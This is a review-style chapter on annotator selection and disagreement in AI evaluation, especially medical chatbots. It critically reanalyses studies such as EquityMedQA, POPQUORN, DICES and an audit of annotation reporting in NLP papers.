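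Nor were the consumers a single category.

| Age of consumer | Ratings that reported bias |
|---|---|
| 18–24 | 68.3% |
| 25–34 | 64.5% |
| 35–44 | 43.2% |
| 45–54 | 37.2% |
| 55–64 | 24.0% |
| 65 and over | 21.7% |

The oldest consumers reported bias exactly as often as the equity experts. The 47-point gap between the oldest and youngest consumers was larger than the gap between consumers as a whole and physicians. A consumer panel recruited mainly from retired people would have reported bias in Med-PaLM 2 about a third as often as one recruited from people in their early twenties.

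Careless answers could explain some of the age gap. Someone who clicked one of the three options at random would report bias two-thirds of the time, which is close to the rate in the two youngest groups. However, Pfohl and colleagues removed participants who failed quality checks. The gap was also widest for particular kinds of bias, such as stereotyping and leaving out social causes of inequality, which suggests that at least part of it reflects real differences of opinion.

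Black participants reported bias in 58.6% of ratings and White participants in 37.1%. After adjusting for age and gender, Black participants had about 1.8 times the odds of reporting bias that White participants had, a statistically significant difference. But the analysis appears to treat each person's three ratings as independent. If those ratings had a correlation of 0.3, the confidence interval would be about a quarter wider and would just include no difference. The age effect is large enough to remain significant after this correction. Asian participants reported bias in 61.1% of ratings, but there were only 12 of them. Differences between men and women were not significant.

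None of this shows which group was right, because most of the questions had no answer key. The exception was a set of nine questions about known racial misconceptions in medicine. Five physicians and five equity experts rated the answers to these. One answer from Med-PaLM 2 repeated the false belief that Black and White patients have skin of different thickness, but only one physician and one equity expert reported bias in it. Most raters also accepted answers recommending an outdated kidney formula that adjusts for race. Professionals can therefore report little bias because they missed it, so the physicians' 7.8% is not a safe standard for judging whether consumers reported too much.

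### Did the treatment work?

Floyd, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Physician and Patient Agreement*, asked physicians and patients the same question about the same clinical notes, which described follow-up visits for fractures of the upper arm near the shoulder. Five patients with experience of orthopaedic injuries had helped define four labels: treatment success, improvement, deterioration and treatment failure.

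Four trainee orthopaedic surgeons labelled 1,000 notes, and a senior surgeon settled their disagreements. Floyd and colleagues then selected 25 notes with each label. Two patients with a history of orthopaedic conditions received an hour's training and labelled these 100 notes. The manager of a patient engagement programme settled their disagreements. For the main analysis, the researchers merged every label except "treatment success" into "failure".

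| | Patients: success | Patients: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians: success | 11 | 14 |
| Physicians: failure | 8 | 67 |

The physicians and patients agreed on 78 notes. Floyd and colleagues report a kappa of 0.32 between the groups, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.55, although the table gives 0.36. Agreement within the groups was not much better. Kappa was 0.49 among the physicians on the full 1,000 notes, and 0.41 between the two patients on the 89 notes that both felt able to label. The intervals are wide, so physicians and patients may have disagreed no more than two members of the same group would.

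Patients rejected 14 of the physicians' 25 successes but counted eight of the physicians' failures as successes. Floyd and colleagues infer from the 14 rejections that patients defined success more strictly. But if each of the 22 disagreements had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 29% of the time.

The individual labels weaken the inference further. One patient labelled 19 notes as successes and the other labelled 35, so one was stricter than the physicians and the other more lenient. They agreed on 15 successes, and the final patient labels contained 19. If those 15 were kept, the programme manager, who settled the patients' disagreements, accepted at most four more. So the apparent strictness of "patients" depended heavily on one person's decisions.

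The analysis also merged improvement with failure, so if a physician called a recovering shoulder a success and a patient called it an improvement, they were counted as disagreeing. Floyd and colleagues conclude that failure is easier to recognise, because the patients agreed with 67 of the physicians' 75 failure labels but only 11 of their 25 success labels. Yet the patients labelled 81% of all notes as failures, so they would have matched about 61 of the 75 by chance.

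Floyd and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and covered a single condition, and that the patients' lack of medical training may have affected their labels. Another limitation is that the patients were reading clinicians' accounts of someone else's arm fracture. They could give a patient's view of what counts as recovery, but only the person with the fracture could say whether they were satisfied with the outcome.

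### Physicians who decide what matters to patients

Some projects ask professionals to judge what patients need. Chen, Zheng and Yu (2016), in *Finding Important Terms for Patients in Their Electronic Health Records*, wanted software to pick out the medical terms a patient most needs to understand. They asked physicians to choose at least five terms in each of 90 notes. Two physicians read each note, and only terms that both chose became reference labels. This produced 793 terms, about nine per note, and agreement between the physicians had a kappa of 0.51.

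In a note about a man with a raised platelet count, the physicians chose Crohn disease, diabetes, one drug for each of those diseases, and the name for the raised platelet count. They left out many unfamiliar words, such as the term for vomiting blood, which the patient had not done. They generally chose conditions of immediate concern over the patient's other illnesses.

Chen and colleagues give two reasons for relying on physicians. Choosing the important terms requires understanding the whole note, and earlier research had found that even people with degrees struggle to do this. Physicians also have training in communicating with patients and understanding their needs.

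The first reason justifies not asking patients to mark up a note unaided. But Floyd and colleagues' two patients labeled most of their notes after an hour's training, so a project could explain a note to patients before asking what matters to them. The second reason assumes that physicians know what patients care about, and without patients' answers there was no way to check this. A man with Crohn disease might care more about whether he can keep working than about the name of his drug. Chen and colleagues asked annotators for the terms most medically relevant to the patient's health and treatment, so their labels are best understood as measuring medical relevance.

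Some indirect evidence suggests that the physicians' choices overlapped with the public's interests. Of the terms they marked as important, 89% appeared in a vocabulary drawn from sources such as health searches and online forums, compared with 76% of the other terms. The difference is modest, and a term can appear in the vocabulary without mattering to a particular patient.

### Using patients' pain as the label

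Patients have the strongest claim to authority on questions about their own experience. Physicians usually judge the severity of knee osteoarthritis by grading an X-ray, but patients from disadvantaged groups report more pain than others with the same grade. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, these patients consequently fail to qualify for knee replacements and more often receive risky opioid painkillers. Their extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from something inside it that the grade doesn't measure.

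In *An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Unexplained Pain Disparities in Underserved Populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient reported in that knee, rather than only to reproduce radiologists' grades. Their data covered 4,172 people and 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one point in time. Black patients had severe pain in 58% of observations, compared with 38% for patients overall. The researchers trained the model on 2,877 of these people and tested it on the other 1,295, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, a review of the field.

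They then measured the gap in pain between Black patients and others whose knee problems were equally severe, using either the radiologists' grade or the model's prediction to measure severity. The model's predictions accounted for about five times as much of the racial gap as the standard grades did (95% confidence interval, 3.2 to 11.8 times). Results were similar for patients with lower incomes or less education. The model also predicted patients' pain 61% better than traditional measures, according to *Assessing Pain Research*, another review.

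The model's only input was the X-ray, so the part of the gap it explained must correspond to something visible in the image that the standard grade leaves out. The radiologists may still have applied their scale correctly, and a model trained to copy their grades would also have missed whatever the scale omits.

The model still used radiologists' knowledge, because it also learned to predict 19 features that they look for in X-rays. Pierson and colleagues traced the reduction in the unexplained gap to the racial and socioeconomic diversity of the patients in the training data. Reported pain shows who is suffering, but predicting it accurately doesn't show who would benefit from surgery. That would require labels recording how patients fared after their operations.

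### Formerly gang-involved youth as experts

People with lived experience can also interpret what others write, but with less authority than when they describe themselves. Frey, Patton and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, hired young people formerly involved in gangs to interpret Twitter posts, and called them "domain experts", a term that usually implies professional training. They reasoned that algorithms cannot accurately interpret the offline context of posts from marginalised communities, which may lead to dangerous assumptions about the people in those communities.

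The *CrowdWorkSheets* example of Chicago residents and social work students came from related research that aimed to build a system to detect aggression and loss in posts by gang-involved youth. Chicago-based domain experts and graduate students annotated 1,851 tweets that contained images. The researchers took the disagreements between the two groups as evidence that such posts need annotators who know the community.

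In a hypothetical case, a student might read a post that names a street and a dead friend as a threat, while someone from the neighbourhood would recognise it as mourning. If the student's reading became the reference label, a model could learn to classify grief as aggression. But someone who left a gang several years ago may also misread newer slang, so their labels need checking with the people who wrote the posts.

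### When patients misjudge accuracy

Patients who judge their own pain correctly can still be wrong about medicine. Someone who finds a chatbot's answer clear and reassuring may not notice that it recommends a dangerous dose.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) left the medical judgments to physicians. They had three chatbots each answer 30 questions from a medical forum on Reddit. Five physicians rated the answers on qualities such as accuracy, completeness and potential harm. Ten lay raters, with an average age of about 25, rated whether the same answers were trustworthy, were easy to understand and gave clear steps to take. Both groups used a five-point scale and did not know which chatbot had written which answer.

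| Quality | Rated by | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | Physicians | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness | Physicians | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Trustworthiness | Lay raters | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Actionability | Lay raters | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Ease of understanding | Lay raters | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

Lay raters found the chatbots about equally trustworthy, but they saw a larger difference in actionability (0.71 points) than the physicians saw in accuracy (0.54). This conflicts with Afolabi and colleagues' statement that the lay ratings differed little between the chatbots. Lay raters also found the most accurate chatbot's answers the hardest to understand. Among ChatGPT's answers, those that physicians rated as more accurate tended to be harder for lay raters to follow (correlation −0.37).

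Trust correlated only weakly with accuracy for ChatGPT's answers (0.03) and Claude's (0.12), but more strongly for Gemini's (0.47). This is only weak evidence that lay readers can't tell when an answer is medically wrong, because there were just 30 answers per chatbot and the ratings were noisy. The reliability of the panels' average scores was 0.49 for the five physicians and 0.50 for the ten lay raters. With that much noise, even a perfect relationship between trust and accuracy would produce a correlation of only about 0.5.

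Giving each group its own questions makes good use of what its members know, because laypeople usually can't judge whether an answer is accurate and physicians can't judge whether a layperson will find it easy to follow. Combining the ratings can also reveal answers that physicians rate as inaccurate but lay readers rate as trustworthy, which neither group would find alone. These answers are especially dangerous because people are likely to act on them.

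But the design can't show whether the groups disagree, so it can't support Afolabi and colleagues' conclusion that physicians and lay participants were "generally aligned". If a physician gives an answer 2 for accuracy and a lay rater gives it 5 for trustworthiness, both may be right, since a false statement can sound believable. To compare the groups' judgments, the researchers needed to ask both groups at least one of the same questions. For example, the physicians rated whether each answer conveyed the right degree of urgency, but the lay raters did not. If both groups had said how soon the person should see a doctor, the researchers could have counted the cases in which physicians thought care was urgent and lay readers would have waited.

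## How judgements vary with demographic group and country

Among the consumers who rated answers to EquityMedQA, the youngest reported bias about three times as often as the oldest. This result comes from one task with three ratings per person, so it can't show whether such gaps are common. Two larger surveys recruited annotators to compare demographic groups.

### POPQUORN

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, collected 45,000 labels from 1,484 people on Prolific, a site that recruits participants for online studies. Their dataset, POPQUORN, covers four tasks. Annotators rated how offensive Reddit comments were, rated how polite workplace emails were, rewrote emails to sound more polite, or answered questions about a passage by highlighting the answer. Prolific supplied samples that matched the US population on sex, age and race.

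The table shows differences between groups, adjusted for the text and the other characteristics. Both ratings run from 1 to 5, and the reading score (F1) from 0 to 1.

| Comparison | Offensiveness | Politeness | Reading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Black compared with White | +0.29 | +0.13 | −0.03 |
| Hispanic compared with White | −0.30 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
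| Aged 60–64 compared with 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 | 0.00 |
| Graduate degree compared with high school | +0.05 | −0.14 | +0.06 |

The largest gaps in the table are about 0.3 points. They might be smaller on a random selection of comments, because Pei and Jurgens chose many borderline ones, where they expected background to matter most. The pattern changes with the task. Black annotators found the same comments more offensive than White annotators did, but the same emails more polite, so neither group can be called stricter in general. Pei and Jurgens conclude that background matters in all four tasks, but they published no such comparison for rewriting.

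The reading questions have correct answers, so a gap in scores between groups is not a difference of opinion. Pei and Jurgens connect the gap to unequal access to education. They also checked 50 questions with imperfect scores and found that in eight of them the annotators were right and the answer key was wrong. For a task like this, a short reading test would identify good annotators far better than any demographic category.

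Matching volunteers to the population on sex, age and race does not make them a random sample. People without internet access could not take part, and the matching did not account for income, religion or education.

Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with the original scores for the Reddit comments. White annotators' average ratings correlated with those scores at 0.66, while Black and Asian annotators' averages correlated at only about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens infer that the original scores came mainly from White annotators. But the number of raters could explain the whole difference, because each comment had only about nine raters, most of them presumably White, and an average over fewer people is noisier. If one rating has a reliability of 0.29 (the study's overall agreement), the average of six has a reliability of 0.71. Correlations shrink in proportion to the square root of reliability,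 so if the average of six people correlates at 0.66, a single person with the same outlook would correlate at about 0.42.

### Fifty ratings from one person

The regression treated each annotator's ratings of 50 comments as independent evidence about that person's group. The ratings aren't independent, because someone who is easily offended will give high ratings throughout. If such habits accounted for 10% of the variance that remains after allowing for differences between comments, the true standard errors would be about 2.4 times the published ones. The higher ratings from people aged 60 to 64 would still be statistically significant, but the difference between Black and Asian annotators (0.18 points) would not.

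Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed the offensiveness ratings with a model that gives each annotator a personal baseline. No demographic characteristic had a clear effect by itself, but their method shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so this doesn't prove that the groups rate alike. Hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators', so the age gap seems to depend on what a comment contains. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) also reports that gender had no significant effect on the labels given to tweets once the model allowed for differences between annotators and between tweets.

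Maurer and colleagues also analysed D3CODE, a dataset in which people from several countries rated the toxicity of online comments. They randomly divided 4,309 annotators into two halves with similar demographics and analysed each half separately. Only about half of the clear demographic effects appeared in both. Some of the others may have narrowly missed the cut-off in one half, but a demographic effect found in one panel may not appear in the next.

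The only characteristic with a clear effect by itself in both halves was how much importance annotators attached to protecting vulnerable people, as measured by a questionnaire. No country had such an effect, but country mattered more in combination with other characteristics, such as age and social status among annotators from Egypt.

### Men and women on four other datasets

*Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* (Biester, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) looked for gender differences in four existing datasets. Annotators had rated the emotions in headlines, the similarity of words, the sentiment of posts and how committed a speaker seemed to a claim.

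To test each difference between men and women, the researchers shuffled the gender labels among the annotators up to 10,000 times and checked how often a larger difference appeared by chance. Shuffling by annotator keeps each person's ratings together, so the test does not treat them as independent. The only significant difference was that men used the middle-strength labels, such as "somewhat positive", more often than women when rating sentiment. Men and women agreed equally well with the combined labels on every dataset, and neither group agreed significantly better with its own members than with the other group.

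The one positive result is doubtful because the researchers looked at charts of the ratings before choosing which difference to test. The null result for headlines is also weak, because only three men and three women rated them. Six people can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and swapping the groups leaves the size of the difference unchanged, so even the most extreme result possible would occur by chance one time in ten.

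The other three datasets had hundreds of annotators each, and their results are consistent with POPQUORN's, where men and women differed by no more than 0.04 points on either rating scale. POPQUORN's gaps were larger for age and race, which Biester and colleagues didn't test, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

### Safety ratings of chatbot conversations

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) asked people to judge the safety of conversations in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad answer. One part of the dataset has 990 conversations rated by people in the United States and India. The other has 350 conversations, all rated by the same 104 people in the United States. These 104 people answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering matters such as harm, unfair bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" counted as that person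 judging the conversation unsafe.

POPQUORN's annotators matched the population, whereas for the 350 conversations the researchers aimed to recruit equal numbers of raters in each combination of four ethnic groups and three age groups. This makes comparisons between groups more precise. However, the overall share of "unsafe" ratings, 33%, does not represent any real population unless it is reweighted to match that population's makeup (post-stratification).

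The majority vote differed from an in-house safety expert's label on 34% of the conversations. In nearly all of these cases, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority did not. Many raters may still have seen the danger, since a majority vote labels a conversation safe even when 45% of raters consider it unsafe. The experts also belonged to the team that defines the rating guidelines, so they were better placed to apply the guidelines as intended.

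*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed both parts together, with 252 raters. Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect by itself for the main groups, but their combination did. East Asian women were less likely than East Asian men to call a conversation unsafe, whereas South Asian women were more likely than South Asian men. In a survey with a single "Asian" category, these opposite differences could cancel out and go undetected.

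Dividing raters into finer categories leaves fewer people in each. Homan and colleagues report that education had a distinctive effect among Indigenous raters, but there were only ten of them. If half of a population considers a conversation unsafe, the share in a random sample of ten could easily fall anywhere from 20% to 80%. A group labelled "Other" seemed 2.6 times as likely as White raters to withhold a "safe" rating, but it had only seven members: four Middle Eastern or North African people, one who chose "Other" and two who declined to answer.

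The age result is also hard to use, because the text reports that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but the corresponding chart's caption says that "unsafe" ratings fell with age.

The comparison across countries is no clearer, because the conversations changed along with the raters' locations. The third phase of data collection used only raters in the United States, and its conversations were different from those in the first phase and chosen to be more clearly adversarial. South Asian raters called an estimated 63% of conversations safe in the first phase and 11% in the third, but we can't tell from this drop how living in India affects judgement.

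Homan and colleagues also removed 31 raters as unreliable, after checking each case by hand. One warning sign was unusually frequent disagreement with the other raters, so the manual check lowers the risk of losing sincere people with minority views.

### A clear gap that predicts poorly

Homan and colleagues highlight one conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Black and White raters judged the conversation as follows.

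| | Unsafe | Safe or unsure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black raters | 16 | 7 | 23 |
| White raters | 9 | 16 | 25 |

The groups differ by 34 percentage points (70% compared with 36%). The 95% confidence interval is wide, about 7 to 60 points, because there were so few raters. But a gap of 34 points would matter a great deal, because a pool of Black raters would label the conversation unsafe and a pool of White raters would not.

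Now suppose someone has to guess each rater's answer. Guessing "unsafe" for everyone is right for 25 of the 48 people, or 52%. Guessing "unsafe" for Black raters and "not unsafe" for White raters is right for 32, or 67%. Knowing a rater's race helps, but a third of the guesses are still wrong. The share of variance that race explains is the squared correlation between race and answer:

(16 × 16 − 7 × 9)² / (23 × 25 × 25 × 23) = 0.11

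Even a 34-point gap explains only 11% of the variance in judgements. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation because it divided the raters, and most gaps are smaller. If 55% of one group and 45% of an equally large group call something unsafe, group membership explains 1% of the variance, and guessing a rater's judgement from their group is right 55% of the time.

A gap between group averages matters when a project estimates what a whole population thinks, but it doesn't mean that one member can represent a group. If the project had hired a single Black rater to represent Black raters' view of this conversation, it would have had a 30% chance of recording the opposite of what most of them thought.

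### How much demographics explain

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) calculated the share of variance in labels explained by annotators' characteristics in ten datasets. For comparison, they did the same for votes in the 2012 US presidential election.

| What people judged | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Social acceptability of actions, international volunteers | 0.5% |
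| Politeness of emails (POPQUORN) | 1.4% |
| Offensiveness of comments (POPQUORN) | 2.9% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 3.6% |
| Irony | 9.1% |
| Social acceptability of actions, mostly US crowd workers | 9.7% |
| Toxicity of social media posts | 10.6% |
| Presidential vote | 71.9% |

Two of these rows concern social acceptability, but one figure is about 20 times the other, so the signal evidently depends on the particular texts and annotators as well as the kind of question. The figures for sentiment, toxicity and voting also include attitudes, and the last two include behaviour, so they overstate what age, sex and ethnicity alone could explain.

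These shares would be higher if the ratings were less noisy, because an annotator's background can't predict careless mistakes. Hu and Collier's model also leaves out combinations of characteristics, such as being both young and Black. But some of POPQUORN's 2.9% is probably chance, because the model used more than a dozen demographic categories to fit the rating habits of 262 people.

Hu and Collier then asked the 2023 version of GPT-4 to predict individual ratings with and without a description of the annotator. On three of the four datasets, its predictions explained slightly less of the variance when it had the description. Other models sometimes improved with the description, but the average gains were modest.

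### A signal that varies by task

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, built a model that predicts each annotator's rating from the text and the annotator's identity and demographics. The model contains several subnetworks and learns which of them to use for which annotators. The "experts" in the title are these subnetworks, not people. The researchers also recorded the largest coefficient for any demographic characteristic in a simpler regression.

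| Task | Strongest characteristic | Coefficient | How the new model compared with its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | Race | 0.56 | Worse than the best rival |
| Offensiveness (POPQUORN) | Age | 1.35 | Best, except when grouped by race |
| Politeness (POPQUORN) | Race | 1.43 | Tied for best when grouped by gender or education |
| Toxicity | Age | 2.06 | Best for every group |
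| Doctor–patient communication | Age | 2.53 | Best, or tied when grouped by gender |

The ranking of tasks is informative, but the coefficients don't measure shares of variance or typical gaps between groups. In Pei and Jurgens's offensiveness results, the largest gap between any two age groups was about 0.5 points, so a coefficient of 1.35 from the same data may well reflect a small or unusual group. The tasks also use different rating scales.

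The weak result for DICES may come partly from the data that Xu and colleagues used. They list 123 raters, the number before Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 for suspiciously fast or uniform answers. Random answers would make any real difference between groups look smaller.

Demographics alone don't explain the model's success either. Except on toxicity, at least 85% of annotators appeared in both the training and test data, so the model could learn that a particular annotator rates harshly without knowing their age. The toxicity result is the most persuasive evidence that demographics help, because only 40% of those annotators appeared in both.

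The last row is the most relevant to health projects. Age was the characteristic most strongly associated with how people judged doctors' communication with patients, as it was among EquityMedQA's consumers. These two results give a project that asks the public to rate health communication good reason to check the ages of its annotators.

### Medically trained annotators of 17 nationalities

People who have studied medicine may also judge differently depending on where they learned it. Roy, Khatua and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used Prolific to recruit 44 people with degrees in medicine, biomedical science or a related field. The participants came from 17 nationalities and lived in 11 countries, and three-quarters had worked in clinical settings.

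The annotators read 300 explanations that GPT-4 gave for wrong answers to questions from the US medical licensing examination. They sorted the errors into seven types, such as sticking with a wrong diagnosis or making an unsupported medical claim. They could also call the response reasonable or say that no type fitted. Three people labelled each explanation, and the researchers kept a label only if at least two had chosen it.

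Roy and colleagues describe the agreement as reasonably high, with a median overlap of 64%. But their measure also counts it as agreement when both annotators reject a category. If two people each choose just one of the nine categories, and their choices differ, they still agree in rejecting the other seven. If each "yes" or "no" counts as a label, they share 7 of 11 distinct labels, which is 64%. On 109 of the 300 explanations, no category got two votes.

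Among the rest, about 29% of the explanations counted as reasonable, even though GPT-4 had picked the wrong option. The annotators may have found a bad argument persuasive or considered the answer defensible. In their feedback, two annotators questioned the official answers, arguing that another option was correct or that GPT-4's choice was less good rather than wrong.

Differences in national training could have contributed, and Roy and colleagues name them as a limitation. Their study can't test this because it had fewer than three people per nationality on average, 26 of the 44 lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and different people labelled different explanations. Nationality is also a poor guide to training, since a Nigerian doctor may have studied in London. HealthBench's cohort, drawn from 60 countries, has a similar weakness because nearly every case had only two graders.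 To measure the effect of training, a study would need a sizeable group from each of a few medical systems, all labelling the same items.

### Benchmarks written for one place

Some projects avoid mixing medical systems by building a test for just one. Zheng and colleagues did this with ClinConsensus, the Chinese benchmark of open-ended cases. They had 141 licensed physicians in China write its 2,500 cases, either inventing a scenario or adapting a real patient's record with identifying details removed. A second physician reviewed each case. Senior clinicians then audited about a fifth of the cases that remained after screening, checking the description, scoring criteria and reference answer against Chinese and international guidelines.

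Physicians based the criteria on the scenario, guidelines and local medical practice, and some criteria test whether an answer complies with local regulations. An answer that fully follows American guidance could therefore lose points if Chinese hospitals handle the case differently. All criteria carry equal weight, so failing a regulatory criterion lowers the score as much as overlooking a dangerous symptom.

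This design describes well what the participating Chinese physicians expect, but it can't show how their expectations differ from those of physicians elsewhere, who wrote no criteria for the same cases. Standards of practice also vary within a country. The physicians whose answers set the passing threshold worked at Class A tertiary hospitals, China's top tier, and a village doctor with fewer tests available might reasonably answer differently.

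AfriMed-QA is a collection of English-language medical questions from medical schools in several African countries, which makes it useful for testing whether a model knows medicine as African schools teach it. But for questions that depend on local practice, a reviewer's country matters as much as their specialty, because two countries in the same region can have different treatment guidelines, and a reviewer from one may reject an answer that is correct in the other.

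### Differences of fact and differences of value

Annotators in two countries may disagree about an answer because local conditions differ. A child with a fever should be tested for malaria where the disease is common, but usually not where it is absent and the child hasn't travelled. A drug may be the obvious choice in one country and unavailable in another. Both annotators can then be right, and averaging their ratings would give a score that is correct in neither place. The reference label has to specify the place, and someone who knows the local conditions has to check it.

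Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same facts. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to keep a cancer diagnosis from their elderly parent. One annotator may think the parent has a right to know, and another may think the family should decide. For such questions, a project should report how opinions divide within countries as well as between them, because the surveys of offensiveness and safety suggest that people from the same group will often disagree.

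National guidelines combine facts with value judgements. Suppose one country recommends breast screening from age 40 and another from 50. Each recommendation is a fact that anyone can look up, but the committees that wrote the guidelines may have had the same evidence about cancers found and false alarms raised, and weighed it differently. An annotator who marks "start at 40" as wrong may be reporting the local rule or expressing a view about how many false alarms are acceptable.

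To find out why annotators disagree, a project can have them judge each answer twice, first as written and then with the country, the available drugs and the relevant guideline stated in the question. If the disagreement disappears, it came from different assumptions about the facts, and the project can fix it by adding those details to the item. If annotators still disagree, for example about whether to tell a parent, adding details won't help, and the project has to decide whose views the label should represent.

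## What papers report and what annotators and practitioners say

Published papers often omit much of the information about annotators that readers need to judge whether a pool suited its task. The main evidence about the instructions and pressures that annotators face at work comes from interviews and news reports.

### An audit of 2,667 annotation tasks

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited papers from the leading language-processing venues. They searched titles and abstracts for 34 terms, such as "annotator" and "human evaluation", and found 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025 that described human annotation. They counted 2,667 tasks in these papers, treating each task separately because the same paper may have experts label a dataset and crowd workers rate a model's output.

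Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, read each paper in full and filled in a form with 26 categories. To check its work, twelve academics filled in the same form for 72 tasks from 41 other papers. Two of them worked on each task independently, then settled their differences by discussion or with a third person's help. Gemini matched the settled answers 79.9% of the time, and the academics' independent answers matched each other 79.2% of the time. This comparison slightly favors Gemini because settled answers contain fewer mistakes than one person's first attempt. Gemini matched the academics' original answers 74.8% of the time. It therefore reads these papers about as well as a person does, although two people disagree on about a fifth of the answers.

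| Detail | Share of tasks with the detail reported |
|---|---|
| How annotators were recruited | 90.4% |
| Expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Compensation | 55.9% |
| Education | 39.9% |
| Guidelines that others could reuse | 34.1% |
| Language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training | 18.7% |
| Country of residence | 13.9% |
| Gender | 6.2% |
| Age | 5.4% |
| Country of origin | 2.2% |
| Political orientation | 0.6% |

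These rates may be optimistic, because a keyword search favours papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract. Kunilovskaya and colleagues compared their collection with a random sample that included 1,085 papers with annotation. Where the two differed significantly, the average difference was 5.2 percentage points and the largest was 18.

Another reason the figure for education is too high is that the researchers told Gemini to record education as reported whenever annotators had a high level of expertise. Gemini found that level of expertise in 855 tasks. Without this rule, it might have recorded education as reported in as few as 209 tasks, or 8%.

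Papers don't always need to report annotator demographics. Readers don't need to know the ages of people who highlighted disease names in research abstracts, but age matters when people judge doctors' communication or look for bias in medical answers. Without that information, readers can't tell whose opinions the paper measured. Papers on subjective topics reported demographics somewhat more often than others, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues did not find that their reporting was systematically better overall.

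### Why reported expertise may not be suitable expertise

The audit's 86.5% reporting rate for expertise counts 2,306 tasks as reported, including 1,061 that Gemini classified as needing no special knowledge. Researchers described their annotators' expertise in 1,245 of the other 1,606 tasks, or 78%.

People can also wrongly decide that a task needs no special knowledge. Sorting tweets about sertraline might look like a general language task to someone who doesn't know the drug's side effects.

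Even when a paper describes its annotators, readers may not be able to tell how expert they were. On a form with five answers for expertise (high, medium, mixed, not reported and not needed), Gemini matched the settled answer on only 53% of tasks, and two academics matched each other on 52%. Kunilovskaya and colleagues attribute such low agreement to incomplete or ambiguous descriptions in the papers. This is plausible, since the academics agreed almost perfectly on whether a paper gave its annotators' ages.

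The share of tasks with highly expert annotators rose from 19% in 2018–2021 to 37% in 2022–2025, while the share that used crowd workers alone fell from 47% to 25%. These figures may overstate progress, because "high" expertise means only that the paper describes people with relevant specialised knowledge, not that anyone tested them. All three pharmacists in the *TwiMed* selection test would probably qualify, although one had trouble reading English.

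Clinical papers have similar gaps. *A scoping review of natural language processing of radiology reports* (Saha, Burns and Kulkarni, 2023) examined 44 studies of software that reads radiology reports about breast cancer. Thirty-three gave some information about the expertise of their annotators, who ranged from students without medical training to radiologists. A study could therefore be among the 33 because it disclosed that its annotators were not clinicians.

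Eight of the 44 studies used labels from earlier work. Of the other 36 studies, 33 described some part of the annotation process, but only 12 (a third) analysed agreement between annotators or how much their labels varied. In the language-processing audit, about 40% of tasks had a reported agreement measure. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the audit includes tasks with a single annotator, for which agreement can't be calculated. Still, they give no evidence that researchers document labels more carefully when the subject is medical.

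### Evaluation studies and the 2022 checklist

Researchers described annotators less fully when they hired them to rate a model's output than when they hired them to build a dataset. For dataset building, they were significantly more likely to report at least one of four safeguards: training, a way of settling disagreements, filtering of poor annotations, or an agreement measure. They were also more likely to give details of recruitment and pay.

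A likely reason is that the labels are the main product of a dataset paper, whereas a human evaluation may take up a few paragraphs at the end of a paper about a new model. Yet the value of a finding that doctors preferred one chatbot to another depends almost entirely on who the doctors were. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also suspect that some researchers rate their own models' output without disclosing it. These raters might know the subject well, but they have an interest in the result.

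In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs many of these conferences, introduced a checklist that asks authors to consider their data, annotation and ethics. To look for an effect, Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of applicable details that its paper reported. They then fitted one trend to the scores before 2022 and another to those from 2022 onward, and measured the jump between the two trends and the change in slope.

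Scores rose steadily from 2018, moved up slightly in 2022, and then rose more slowly. They levelled off at about the same time for evaluations and datasets, so the growing number of evaluation studies doesn't explain the change.

A simple comparison of the years before and after the checklist would have made it look far more successful, because it would have included any improvement that was already under way. The share of tasks with reusable guidelines rose from 20% to 40%, and the share with information about compensation from 38% to 63%. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that the checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading, helped by a similar checklist that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had introduced in 2021.

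However, this is weak evidence that the checklist failed. The earlier trend covers only four years, and growth had to slow eventually because no score can exceed 1. There is also no comparison group of similar conferences without a checklist to show what would have happened otherwise.

Reporting got worse on some points. The share of tasks for which researchers stated how many people labelled each item fell from 69% to 63%. Without that number, readers can't tell whether a reference label is one person's opinion or the majority view of fifteen people.

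### Why teams seldom recruit for diversity

When a paper doesn't report annotator demographics, the team may have kept poor records or never considered who its annotators were. Kapania, Taylor and Wang (2023), in *Annotator Diversity in Data Practices*, surveyed 44 people who work on machine learning and interviewed 16. Participants had thoughtful views about annotator diversity but rarely designed their projects to achieve it.

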